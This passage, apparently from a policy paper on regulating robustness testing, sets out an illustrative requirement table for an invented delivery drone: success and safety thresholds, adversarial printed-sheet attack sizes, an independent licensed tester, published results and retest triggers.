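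To make such comparisons possible, the Commission asks in its summary that researchers document how effective and burdensome their evaluations are. A regulator could ask the same of robustness testers.

### A specimen requirement (illustration only)

The example below is for an invented delivery drone that lowers parcels into gardens on a cable. An attacker might lay a printed sheet on the ground to make the drone overlook a person or abandon the delivery. Each completed delivery saves the operator $2 compared with a van, and each abandoned one costs $18 for a second trip, so the operator breaks even when 18/20, or 90%, of deliveries succeed. The public authority wants fewer than 1% of attacked approaches to end with a parcel lowered onto a person. A drone that never delivers would meet this safety threshold but not the 90% success rate the operator needs to break even.

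| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver parcels of up to 2 kg to private gardens in daylight without injuring anyone. |
| Outcome | What the whole drone does: whether it completes the delivery when the garden is empty, and whether it lowers the parcel when a person is underneath. |
| Threshold | At each sheet size up to 0.5 square metres, the drone completes at least 280 of 300 deliveries to an empty garden, which supports a true rate above 90%. In another 300 approaches with a dummy underneath, it never lowers the parcel, which supports a true rate below 1%. |
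| Attack range | No sheet, and printed sheets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 square metre. The attacker knows the drone's model and software. In at least 100 of every 300 approaches with a sheet, the tester uses types of pattern that the maker has never seen. |
| Adversarial training | The maker also submits an adversarially trained version. It may sell either version that passes, and the tester publishes the results of both. |
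| Tester | A laboratory that the aviation authority licenses and assigns. The maker pays a fixed fee, whatever the result. The laboratory simulates the approaches using detection rates measured outdoors, and repeats 60 with a real drone. If the real results differ clearly from the simulation, it corrects the simulation and starts again. |
| Declaration | The tester publishes the results at all five sizes, the area under the delivery curve up to the first size at which either threshold fails, and the number of times the maker has submitted the drone. |
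| Retest trigger | A change to the camera, model or lowering software; a successful attack on a drone in service; a newly published attack within the range; or 12 months since the last test. After a successful attack, the operator stops deliveries in the affected area until the drone passes again. |
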